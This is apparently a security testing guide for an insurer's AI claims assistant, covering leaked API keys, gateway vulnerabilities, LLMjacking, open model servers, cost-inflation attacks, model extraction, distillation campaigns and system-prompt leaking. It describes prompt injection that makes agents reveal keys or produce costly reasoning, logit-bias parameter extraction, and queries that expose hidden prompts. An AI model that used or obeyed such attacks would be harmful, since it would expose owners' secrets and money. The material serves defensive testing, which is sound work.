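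Other applications ask visitors to enter their own provider key. Gu and colleagues found 138 that appeared to log these keys, so a person's key could be exposed without their writing any code. The insurer's testers can check for both problems by putting an invented key in a test copy of the assistant, causing a few errors, and searching every log for the key.

### Checking whether a found key works

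A string that looks like a key might be an expired key, an example from a manual or an unrelated identifier. The safest way to check without using the string is for the testers to give the insurer its first few characters, and for the insurer to look for a matching key in the provider's console.

If that fails, the testers may need to send a request with the key, but only if it belongs to the insurer. They should report a stranger's key without trying it, since rules such as Microsoft's forbid its use. Demir and colleagues tried strangers' keys to measure exposure across the web and then notified the owners, but a penetration tester has no need to try them.

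Their method is still a good model for testing the insurer's own keys. For each provider, they chose a request that required a valid key but didn't change anything or expose sensitive data. The request for Amazon's cloud, for example, returns only the account's identity. They reviewed the checking software before using it, looked only at whether the request succeeded, and didn't store the response. The insurer's testers should also avoid any request that generates text, since that costs money, and should record the time and their own address so that nobody mistakes the check for a theft.

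A successful request shows that the key works, but not what it can do. A refusal is harder to interpret. The owner may have revoked the key or limited it to certain IP addresses, or the provider may have blocked the tester. Demir and colleagues suspect that three providers blocked them during later checks. A report should therefore say that the provider refused the key at a particular time and from a particular IP address, and the insurer should confirm whether the key is no longer valid.

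### What the leak counts measure

Published counts of leaked keys range from under two thousand to tens of millions, mainly because researchers count different things. Demir and colleagues began with about 2 million strings that resembled keys for 14 providers and confirmed 1,748 as live. Nearly all the rejected strings came from a loose pattern for GitHub tokens that also matched ordinary tracking codes. Excluding GitHub and Cloudflare, which had a similar problem, 1,609 of 7,518 candidates (21%) were live.

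Of 1,037 candidate OpenAI keys, 181 were live. OpenAI keys have a distinctive format, and the researchers attribute most rejections for such providers to genuine keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced, so the other 856 strings are probably past leaks rather than false alarms. The total of 1,748 is a minimum, because the researchers recognised 557 types of credential but checked only 14 services, and they scanned only each site's landing page.

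Using a scanner, Gu and colleagues also found 3,418 different secrets written directly into the code or software images of 4,846 applications, about 0.5% of those they collected. They didn't test whether the secrets worked. The most common type was a private encryption key, not an AI key. One official application on the hub Replicate contained an access token belonging to Replicate's own staff account, and the same token was in the images of 76 other applications.

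GitGuardian has by far the largest count, with 28,649,024 new secrets in public code changes on GitHub during 2025, up 34% in a year. About 4.5% of these (1,275,105) were for AI services, up 81%. These are detections, and GitGuardian points out that 46% of critical secrets are of kinds that no automatic check can validate.

None of these studies measured how many keys thieves used, and the evidence of abuse comes mostly from victims. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays reports from developers, including one who faced $82,000 in charges within 48 hours after a Gemini key was stolen. Such reports show that losses can be large, but not what share of exposed keys leads to a loss.

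| Source and place | Found | Shown to be live | Shown to be abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues: websites, 14 providers | About 2 million candidates | 1,748 | Not measured |
| Demir and colleagues: OpenAI keys only | 1,037 candidates | 181 | Not measured |
| Gu and colleagues: code and images on model hubs | 3,418 secrets | Not tested | Not measured |
| GitGuardian: public code changes in 2025 | 28,649,024 secrets | No figure for the total | Not measured |
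| Leon: public Google keys that open Gemini | No figure | 2,863 | Individual reports only, not tied to these keys |

### Replacing a key

Removing a key from a web page doesn't disable it, and copies may survive in caches and archives. Many owners remove the key without revoking it. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the keys they found, and within 14 days exposures fell by about half, from 1,405 to 706, but working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 keys still worked and exposures had risen to 1,019, probably because owners had republished some keys by accident.

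Old keys on GitHub can keep working for years. GitGuardian retested a set of keys that had been valid in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. It attributes this to the fear that changing a key will break a live system.

A rotation test, run before any key is stolen, shows whether that fear is justified. The insurer creates a second provider key, moves the assistant to it, and watches the old key's traffic. Any calls still using the old key come from a program missing from the inventory. Once those calls stop, the insurer disables the old key and the testers run some ordinary claims.

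In Google's leak checklist, the owner also gets the new key working before disabling the old one. This avoids an outage but gives a thief more time to use the old key. If someone is already misusing the key, the insurer may prefer to disable it at once and let handlers process claims by hand for an hour. It should decide this before an incident and name the person who can authorise it at night.

### Timing revocation

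Deleting an API key may not disable it immediately. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, ran ten trials with Google's older type of key. In each trial he created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a success. The time from deletion to the last accepted request ranged from about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Deletions reach Google's servers at different times, so a thief who keeps trying may reach one that still accepts the key.

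A tester who sent a single request could easily miss that a deleted key still works. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial but only 5% in another, where a single request would probably have failed and made the key look dead. At a 5% success rate, if requests were independent, a tester would need to send 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing a success, which would take about 12 to 20 seconds at Leon's rate. Success also varied by location. In the first minute of another trial, 82% of requests from a machine in the eastern United States succeeded, but only 32% from one in South-East Asia.

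The insurer's testers can copy this method with a key created for the test and a request that generates no text. They should first confirm that the key works, then delete it and send requests from several regions, recording each result. Ten trials are enough to show the scale of the delay but not its maximum. If conditions stayed the same, an eleventh trial would have about a one in eleven chance of being the longest yet. Leon sensibly recommends allowing 30 minutes rather than 23, and watching the key's usage throughout.

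How long a key keeps working after revocation depends on its type. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys after about five seconds. Google first declined to fix the slower type, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

How much a delay in revoking a key matters depends on what the key gives access to. At the rate of the $82,000 theft, 23 minutes would cost about $650, far less than if nobody noticed for a weekend. But 23 minutes is enough time to copy a folder of medical reports. The insurer should also measure how long revocation takes at its own gateway. Because LiteLLM caches keys, a dismissed handler's key might keep working until the cached copy expires.

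Investigators may have trouble reconstructing what happened after an incident. Google's console grouped failed requests from all of a project's deleted keys under one label, so Leon couldn't tell which key a request had used. According to Google's documentation, its usage metrics for service accounts also omit requests made with the new auth keys. The testers should therefore check during the alert test that their calls appear in the records the insurer relies on.

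### Why gateways concentrate the risk

The insurer's gateway holds the provider key and the keys of both client companies, and a larger firm's gateway might hold keys for a dozen providers. Two incidents at LiteLLM in spring 2026 show how attackers might reach keys stored together like this without relying on a careless user.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages appeared to search a machine for cloud keys, database passwords and environment variables and send them to the attackers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads in the previous month at about 95 million.

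Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) gives times almost three hours apart, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. At the previous month's average rate, there would have been roughly 88,000 downloads in the shorter period and 390,000 in the longer one, though many would have been of older versions. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed a copy before 16:00 without pinning it (specifying an exact version rather than accepting the newest). The official ready-made server image pinned its components and was unaffected.

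In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to the company's own key management. Its automated build system ran the security scanner Trivy without pinning its version. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were long-lived and stored in environment variables that every step of the build could read, so attackers who compromised Trivy could read them too. The company has since separated the steps and begun moving to short-lived publishing credentials, which would be much less useful if stolen.

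LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on their machines and to pin a safe version such as 1.82.6. That version contained no malicious code, but it had a serious flaw that the company had not yet found. Dholakia and Jaff wrote that, as far as their investigation had shown, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in.

The flaw, CVE-2026-42208, was in the code that checks keys. LiteLLM looks up each caller's key in its database, and versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 put the caller's text directly into the database command. An attacker could therefore use SQL injection, as in McKinsey's Lilli, by sending a command in place of a key. The attacker needed no account because the lookup happens before the gateway decides whether to admit the caller. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and warns that attackers could read the database and perhaps change it.

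Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, say that their bug bounty programme found the flaw and that they released the fix, version 1.83.7, before the advisory. LiteLLM published the advisory on its own page on 20 April. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw on 26 April, 36 hours and 7 minutes after GitHub's global database listed it. Companies that relied on automatic alerts therefore had a day and a half to upgrade before that attempt, compared with more than five days for those watching LiteLLM's page.

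The attacker directly targeted three database tables, which hold the gateway's own keys, the provider credentials and the server's settings. Sysdig saw no use of stolen keys afterwards and didn't confirm that the attacker had obtained any. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* refers to "the extracted keys and credentials", which goes further than Sysdig's evidence.

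Clark nevertheless advises companies to replace every key in any gateway that was vulnerable and reachable from the internet. This is reasonable because an upgrade closes the flaw but doesn't disable a key that someone has already copied. The insurer's testers can rehearse the replacement by asking the insurer to replace every key in a test copy of the gateway and timing how long it takes. They should also check whether the real gateway is reachable from the internet, since two known client companies could connect through a private network.

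### Keys inside AI agents

Agents create more places for keys to leak. A user may paste a key into a conversation, or a developer may put one in the system prompt so that the model can call a service. The application may then copy the key into the conversation history, logs, memory and error messages. Keys can also leak through the settings files that connect agents to MCP tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub.

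A prompt injection could make the model reveal any key it can read, so the best protection is to keep the key out of the model's reach. In one design, the model outputs only the name of a connection, such as "claims database". Software outside the model, called a vault, then adds the key to the request only if the request is going to the approved address. Separately, models may also repeat keys they memorised in training.

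On 27 September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a vault of this kind made by their employer, Corvic (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). In two experiments, they ran code in the environment where an agent's code would run, gave it one connection and made a fixed set of checks, whose expected results they had written down beforehand.

All 16 checks gave the expected result. As a positive control, the researchers confirmed that code with a connection to GitHub could make an authenticated request even though it held no key. They found no key in the environment variables or in the 12 file locations they searched. They also sent requests to websites that echo what they receive, and none of the replies contained the key. When they called OpenAI with the GitHub connection attached, OpenAI refused the request because it had no key.

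The other experiment lacked that control. It connected to an economic data service that requires the key in the URL, but someone had configured the vault to put it elsewhere in the request, so the service rejected the call. Nothing leaked, but that is weaker evidence because the connection never worked.

Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen different checks can't give a failure rate. They also didn't test what happens if an approved website redirects the request elsewhere, an attacker takes over an approved website, or two customers share the vault. The insurer has two tenants, so its testers would need to add that last case. They could store a different invented key for each tenant and check whether a session from one can use the other's key.

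A vault also does little about excessive permissions. On the researchers' own scale, where higher scores mean a more urgent threat, a vault lowers the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. If the insurer's connection can read every claim, an injected model can request every claim without access to the key. The testers should therefore repeat the scope test through the vault, using the car-hire handler's session to request a haulage claim.

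## Theft and overuse of paid inference

A thief who can't open a single claim can still cost the insurer money by running the model on its account. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and there are several ways to take it without paying:

| What happens | Who pays | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone runs models with a stolen key or cloud login | The owner of the account | Authentication, because the thief looks like the owner; also authorisation, if the login can switch on new services |
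| Someone uses a model server left open to the internet | The server's owner, in hardware, electricity or cloud rental | Authentication, which is missing |
| Someone turns a product's free allowance into an API and shares or sells it | The company that gives the allowance away | The quota, which applies to each account and not to each person; often product design too |
| A caller or a planted document makes requests needlessly expensive | Whoever the provider bills, usually the developer | The quota, if it counts requests and not tokens; also product design, if one request can run on without limit |

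LLMjacking means using stolen credentials or exposed servers to run AI models at someone else's expense. Sysdig's definition includes both, although many news reports discuss only stolen credentials.

A control that stops one kind of overuse may not stop another. Better key storage won't stop a legitimate user from sending expensive questions, and limits on the insurer's gateway won't stop a thief who has the provider key and can call the provider directly.

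### Stolen credentials

Much of the recent evidence on losses comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026 with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant had investigated several cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google as saying that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organisations.

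Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one such case, in which an attacker who supplied stolen keys to a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is more than 1,000 calls a minute at an average of just under $2 each, which suggests expensive models with long prompts or answers. At that rate of spending, the 23 minutes that one deleted Google key kept working in Leon's trials would have cost nearly $48,000, compared with about $650 at the rate of the Gemini theft.

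TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* puts the possible cost at six figures in six minutes, which would be about eight times the Jet Night rate. None of the Google statements it quotes gives so short a time.

Services like Jet Night, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", pool stolen access from several victims and route paying customers' requests through it. Google traced stolen keys to Jet Night. The service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google believes the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone is weak evidence, because a reseller could also use free accounts. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the theft and revoked their keys.

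Most of the intruders got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key. In several incidents the intruder switched on AI services that the victim had switched off, so even a company that has never used AI could receive a large AI bill. One attacker exploited CVE-2026-40217, the sandbox flaw in the LiteLLM chain, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Obsidian had only demonstrated that chain, but attackers have now used at least part of it against a real company.

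Another attacker got around rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts, and watched the victim's billing page to track the charges. A limit on each account can't stop this if the attacker can keep creating new ones, so the limit has to cover the whole project.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a faster burst, of nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. According to the journalist Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, an attacker with a long-lived cloud key tried to reach the AI models in May 2026 and was refused. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions and used the administrative console to complete the cloud company's required steps for model access. Many of the later requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers, since they varied in length and used several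 models and regions. Throttling then limited further activity.

The request rate in the burst was more than ninety times the average in the Jet Night case, but the burst may have cost much less. CrowdStrike does not report the final bill, and some of the requests were tiny checks that the service was still available. 200,000 requests would cost $400,000 at $2 each, but only $200 at a tenth of a cent each.

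The attacker's first attempt to run a model was refused. A test that stopped there would have recorded only that the cloud login couldn't run models. The insurer's testers should also check whether the login can grant itself that right, using a separate test project so that they don't change the live one.

### Servers left open

One of the insurer's programmers might experiment with running a model on a cloud machine using Ollama, which has no built-in authentication. A normal installation accepts requests only from its own machine, but the standard Docker set-up and the settings in many tutorials allow requests from any address. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can run the models, delete them or install others.

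In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They probed Ollama's default port on every public IPv4 address once a day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. When a server responded like Ollama, they requested its list of models and, from the second week, its version number. They lost three days of data, leaving 362.

The number of open servers rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last, with a dip in the summer. Over the year, the researchers saw 152,137 different addresses. About 26% of these appeared on only one day and about 10% on at least 90 days, with a median of five days. Cloud machines can change address, so the yearly total probably overstates the number of servers, and the median may understate how long each one stayed open.

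Few owners fixed their exposed systems. For each of five known vulnerabilities, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses running an affected version were later seen running a fixed one. The overall mix of versions improved mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared running newer software.

Published counts of open servers differ by a factor of about nine. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 155,423 Ollama services on 20 April 2025 through FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Five days later, Xu and colleagues' direct scan found 16,821, its highest daily count. FOFA probably kept addresses that no longer responded, while a scan from one place may miss servers that block it. The direct scan better estimates how many servers were open on a given day.

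Neither count shows whether outsiders used the servers. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) studied attackers' behaviour with honeypots, decoy servers that record whoever tries to use them. Their employer, Pillar Security, sells protection for AI systems. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

Cohen and Fogel describe a chain of three operators. The first scanned the internet for open model servers. The second, linked to a site called silver.inc, tested what those servers could do, typically two to eight hours after the scan. The third was the site itself, which sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%. The targets included Ollama servers, test systems with public addresses, and customer-service chatbots with no login or rate limit.

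These were attempts on decoys, so they can't show how many real servers the operation used or what their owners lost. The 35,000 sessions may not all belong to the resale business either, because by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign to find MCP servers, apparently as a way into internal systems.

The short delay between scanning and testing still suggests that attackers may arrive within hours. A yearly penetration test would then find most open servers too late, so the insurer should scan its own addresses after every deployment. The testers should scan from outside the insurer's network and include development machines. When they find a model server, they can request its model list without a key and then with an invented one, because silver.inc's operators also tried placeholder keys. Neither request generates text. A server that returns the list has failed the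 test, and the testers don't need to run or delete a model to prove it.

### Free allowances turned into APIs

Many AI products let people ask a limited number of questions for free through a web page or an app. Software can imitate the web page, pass questions from other programs to the product and return the answers through an API. This works without a stolen key, and the company behind the product pays for the inference.

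Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, searched GitHub for projects that obtained free inference through a product's web page or app, offered an API of their own, and passed requests and answers between the two. The researchers first identified 76 by hand. They then collected 5,032 candidates with keyword searches, used an AI coding agent to trace where each program sent its requests, and checked whether the product receiving them gave free access. People reviewed all 510 projects that passed and confirmed 507.

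After duplicates were removed, these and the first 76 came to 513 projects. They contained 1,588 inference paths (separate routes through the code from an incoming request to a model and back) and connected to 64 AI services. The researchers also reviewed 100 of the roughly 4,500 rejected candidates and found that two should have been included. At that rate, the search would have missed about 90 projects, though a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate.

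The researchers found that 93% of the projects dated from 2026. This may be partly because older projects had stopped working and disappeared, but the number of new projects per month also nearly doubled, from 41 in July to 78 in August. Just over half the projects used the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. On 83% of the paths, the software sent requests directly to the product's servers without opening a browser or the official app. A provider that watches only for automated browsers would miss most of these paths.

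On 304 paths (19.1%), the software could choose among several accounts or rotate through them. Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon's cloud business, gives each free user 50 credits a month, so a person with twenty accounts could collect 1,000. Each request would come from a valid account within its quota, so the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong to one person, which is difficult when colleagues or students share an internet address. Hou and colleagues cite an analysis in which the payments company Stripe suspected this kind of abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies.

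Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or account sharing. Such terms let a provider close an account, but they don't limit what the provider spends before it notices a violation. The study examined the software but didn't measure its use, so it can't show how much inference the projects consumed or what that cost the providers. Half the projects had at most one star, GitHub's form of bookmark, and ten projects had 89% of all the stars.

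The insurer doesn't give away inference now. If it opened the claims assistant to the public without a login, it would have the same problem as the restaurant chain Chipotle, whose support chatbot was turned into a free back end for programming tools. To check for this, testers can ask a public assistant for something harmless and unrelated to its purpose, such as a short computer program. An instruction to refuse such requests is a weak control, like any instruction in a system prompt. Limiting the length of answers and the number of tokens each visitor can use per day would make the assistant much less attractive to freeloaders, even when it fails to refuse.

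### Requests built to run up cost

An attacker may also want to run up the victim's bill, or may not care how large it gets. Reasoning models make it easier to cause a large bill because their hidden reasoning is charged for, and a question with many conditions to reconcile can produce far more reasoning than a simple question of the same length. The answer may still be short and correct, so a user sees only a delay.

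The expensive text can also come from someone other than the caller. Zhou and colleagues list higher costs among the aims of people who plant content in documents and web pages. A garage could send the insurer an invoice containing text that makes the model produce long, useless reasoning each time a handler opens the claim. In an agent, planted text might also cause repeated tool calls, each of which sends the growing prompt back to the model. The garage would gain nothing directly, but a competitor or an extortionist might.

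It is unclear how often attackers push AI services beyond normal use specifically to cause financial harm. CrowdStrike calls this "cost harvesting". It was the most common technique in the "impact" category of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, over the past year. But Cohen and Fogel apply the same ATLAS label to ordinary unauthorised use of computing power, so a count of incidents under that label may include thieves who only wanted free inference. There is also little research on the subject, as only 13.3% of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues classified concerned availability and cost or two other neglected goals.

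To see how much a request limit can miss, suppose the insurer allows a key 60 requests a minute, or 3,600 an hour. At a price of $1 per million output tokens, and leaving out the cost of the prompts, the bill depends on the length of the output:

| Output tokens per request, including hidden working | Tokens per hour | Cost per hour | Cost over a 60-hour weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 million | $1.80 | $108 |
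| 50,000 | 180 million | $180 | $10,800 |

The request count is the same in both rows. At $20 per million tokens, the hourly bills would be $36 and $3,600. Prices vary widely between models, but the ratio between the two bills stays at 100 to 1.

A limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute would not affect the ordinary user, since 60 short answers use only 30,000. It would limit the attacker to two long answers a minute, or $6 an hour at the lower price. The insurer should also cap the output of each request and the number of tool calls per question. Testers need to check that the output cap includes hidden reasoning. They should also try a few unusually hard but genuine claims, because a model that reaches the cap while reasoning may return no answer but still incur a charge.

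### Testing limits on a small budget

To test whether a limit works without spending a production-sized budget, testers can ask the insurer to create a test tenant with very low limits on the same gateway, then exceed those limits. This also avoids flooding the provider with requests, which its rules may forbid.

Suppose the test tenant has two users. The first has keys A and B, and the second has key C. The insurer sets limits of $1 for each key, $1.50 for each user and $2 for the tenant. Every request costs about one cent, and the testers send them one at a time:

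| Step | Expected result | Total spent | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend with key A | Refusal after $1 | $1.00 | The key limit doesn't work |
| Switch to key B | Refusal after another 50 cents | $1.50 | The user limit doesn't cover all of a user's keys |
| Delete both keys and make a new one for the same user | Immediate refusal | $1.50 | A new key resets the user's total |
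| Switch to key C | Refusal after another 50 cents | $2.00 | The tenant limit doesn't cover all users |
| Send one request from a second test tenant | An answer | $2.01 | One tenant can use up another's budget |

The amounts are staggered so that only one limit can cause each refusal. The third step imitates the attacker who kept replacing service accounts. If the insurer lets tenants add their own users, the testers should also add a third user after the fourth step and confirm that the new account is refused. They should stop the test manually at $3, in case none of the limits works.

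**Simultaneous requests.** A gateway that adds up spending only after each answer can let through several requests that together exceed the limit. To check for this, testers reset the total, spend until one cent remains and then send 20 one-cent requests at once. If all 20 succeed, the overspend is only 19 cents, but 200 simultaneous requests of 50,000 tokens each would cost $10 at $1 per million tokens and $200 at $20. The gateway can prevent this by reserving the maximum cost of each request before forwarding it.

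The token limit needs a separate test. The testers can set it to 5,000 tokens a minute, leave the request limit at 60, and send a few requests that each produce 2,000 tokens. The gateway should refuse one long before the request count reaches 60. Afterwards they should check the settings of every real key, user and tenant, because a limit that works on the test tenant may not have been set for every customer.

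**The provider's spending cap.** The gateway's limits don't protect the insurer's provider key, so the insurer also needs a limit in its account with the provider. Some budget settings stop further calls, and others only send a message. The testers can create a separate project with a $5 budget, spend the $5, and then send a one-cent request every ten minutes for a day. This adds at most $1.44 and shows whether calls stop, and how long after the budget is spent. If they never stop, the setting is only an alert, and the insurer should not count it as a cap.

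If the cap does stop calls, the insurer could keep its experiments in a separate project from the assistant, so that a key stolen from an experiment can't be used to exhaust the assistant's budget and shut it down. The insurer should also decide who may raise the cap in an emergency, and the testers should confirm that the assistant's own credentials can't be used to raise it.

**Alert delay.** The loss from a stolen key is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the time until the key stops working, which includes the wait for an alert, for somebody to act on it, and for revocation to take effect. At the Jet Night rate of about $2,000 a minute, an alert after 15 minutes, a response 30 minutes later and one minute for revocation would mean a loss of $92,000. A working cap of $500 a day would limit that loss to about $500 even if nobody read the alert. An insurer that waits for the bill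 may not notice for weeks, and Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, warns that periodic billing can hide a theft until the thief has used a very large number of tokens.

Alerts based only on spending may also miss the start of an attack. Google found that one group checked stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts. Testers should therefore make the test call from an unfamiliar address tiny, and send another to a model the assistant never uses. In the test project, they should also enable a disabled AI service and create a new service account. They should record when each alert arrives and when a person responds, and repeat one of the actions at night or over a weekend.

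These tests should cost less than $10 in total. A more expensive model makes little difference because the main limits are in dollars. Testers only need to shorten the requests to keep each at about a cent.

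## Extraction and leakage through permitted queries

A caller who holds a valid key, pays for every request and stays within every limit can still learn things the owner meant to keep private. For the insurer, these could be details of the provider's model, the insurer's standing instructions, the claims it used for fine-tuning, or the haulage firm's questions. Each request looks normal in an access log, so testers usually have to plant information and check whether queries reveal it.

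### Recovering a model's parameters

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or training an imitation of it, from its answers. The text of the answers is enough to train an imitation, but exact recovery requires some of the numbers the model computed to produce that text.

A language model's last step turns an internal list of h numbers into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a large table of parameters, W:

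logits = W · g(p)

Here g(p) is the internal list that the model computes for prompt p. A vocabulary might hold 100,000 tokens while h is only 4,000, so the 100,000 scores can vary in at most 4,000 independent ways. Someone who collects the full scores for more than 4,000 different prompts can find h by counting those ways, and can then calculate W up to a change of coordinates.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) applied this idea to commercial services. The researchers knew of no production API that returned all the scores, but some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let callers add a bias to any token. A caller could use a large bias to push an unlikely token into the reported list, then subtract the bias to find the original score. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attack recovered this layer from OpenAI production models for less than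 $20, and the researchers estimated a cost of less than $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Providers then restricted both features.

With the sizes above, the final layer would have 400 million parameters, which is a small part of a large model and not enough to run it. The attack mattered more for showing that two harmless-looking options could together reveal parameters.

The insurer's testers can check whether its chat endpoint still passes such options to the provider by sending one request for token probabilities and another with a bias, then seeing whether either has any effect. If the claims assistant doesn't need the options, the gateway should remove them. If it uses probabilities, for example to flag doubtful summaries, the application can read them without returning them to the caller.

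A model's identity is harder to hide. Zhou and colleagues describe a tool that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when the system prompt was unknown.

### Training an imitation

Developers often train a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" model's answers, a method called distillation. It is legitimate when the teacher's owner agrees. In February 2026, three American companies publicised attempts to do it without permission. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which the service normally summarises. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI complained about Chinese developers in a letter to US lawmakers. Anthropic's *Detecting and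 preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Later figures were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
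| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The other two labs used intermediaries. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, apparently to collect such transcripts.

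An earlier Anthropic letter, reported by Lawfare, attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The September total is five times as large and covers a period that only partly overlaps. Either most of the traffic came after 5 June, or Anthropic later linked more accounts to the company.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, a rate that a programmer using a coding agent could easily reach. Limiting queries per account would therefore do little to stop such a campaign, as is also the case with pooled free accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends looking for new accounts that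 immediately use their full allowance, and comparing evidence between model providers, cloud companies and resellers.

The three agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but this could harm honest customers. If a storm brought the insurer thousands of claims in a day and the provider mistook the surge for distillation, the claims assistant could start giving worse answers without any error message. The insurer's fixed set of 100 prompts might reveal the change.

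The campaigns' scale is better established than their results. A provider can count its own traffic, but outsiders can't fully check the evidence linking that traffic to particular labs. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The list must either cover later versions of DeepSeek's models or contain mistakes.

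How much a student model gains is also disputed. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that imitation models mostly picked up a teacher's style and seldom its knowledge or ability. Anthropic reports that its own research produced significant gains in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Both could be right, because the recent campaigns collected reasoning and long agent tasks, which give a student much more to learn from than short answers. But exchange counts alone can't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

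Anthropic has changed its interface in response. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, with a reference that the API can use to look up the original in later calls. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning in new sessions. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't alter the system prompt, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers commonly altered these to make the model reveal its reasoning. Neither change stops a lab from buying logs of honest customers' conversations.

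Google Threat Intelligence Group considers distillation a risk mainly to companies that develop models or offer them as a service, including those with custom models. A rival could therefore target the insurer's fine-tuned claims model. The insurer's testers can check for this risk without training a copy. They can send several hundred varied, invented claims through two test accounts, keep each account under its alert threshold, and see whether anyone notices the combined pattern.

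### Hidden system prompts

Developers often tell a model to keep its system prompt secret. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested how well this works on 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms. They sent each application a set of known prompt-leaking queries, repeating each one ten times.

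The researchers couldn't see the real prompts, so they asked developers to confirm the leaks where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten answers revealed text with the same meaning and two people agreed that it was the system prompt. By these criteria, 1,064 applications leaked their prompts, between 81.0% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform.

The seven-in-ten rule can err in both directions. A query that worked half the time would meet it only about 17% of the time, so the rule may have missed some leaks. A model might also invent the same plausible prompt repeatedly, which the rule would count as a leak, although that seems unlikely for long, detailed prompts.

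About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against revealing the prompt, so such instructions often fail. The researchers don't give the corresponding share for the 136 applications that didn't leak, so it's unclear how much the instructions help.

Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, but few contained anything more sensitive:

| Information in the leaked prompts | Share of leaking applications |
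|---|---|
| Tool names, parameters and other workflow details | 5.1% |
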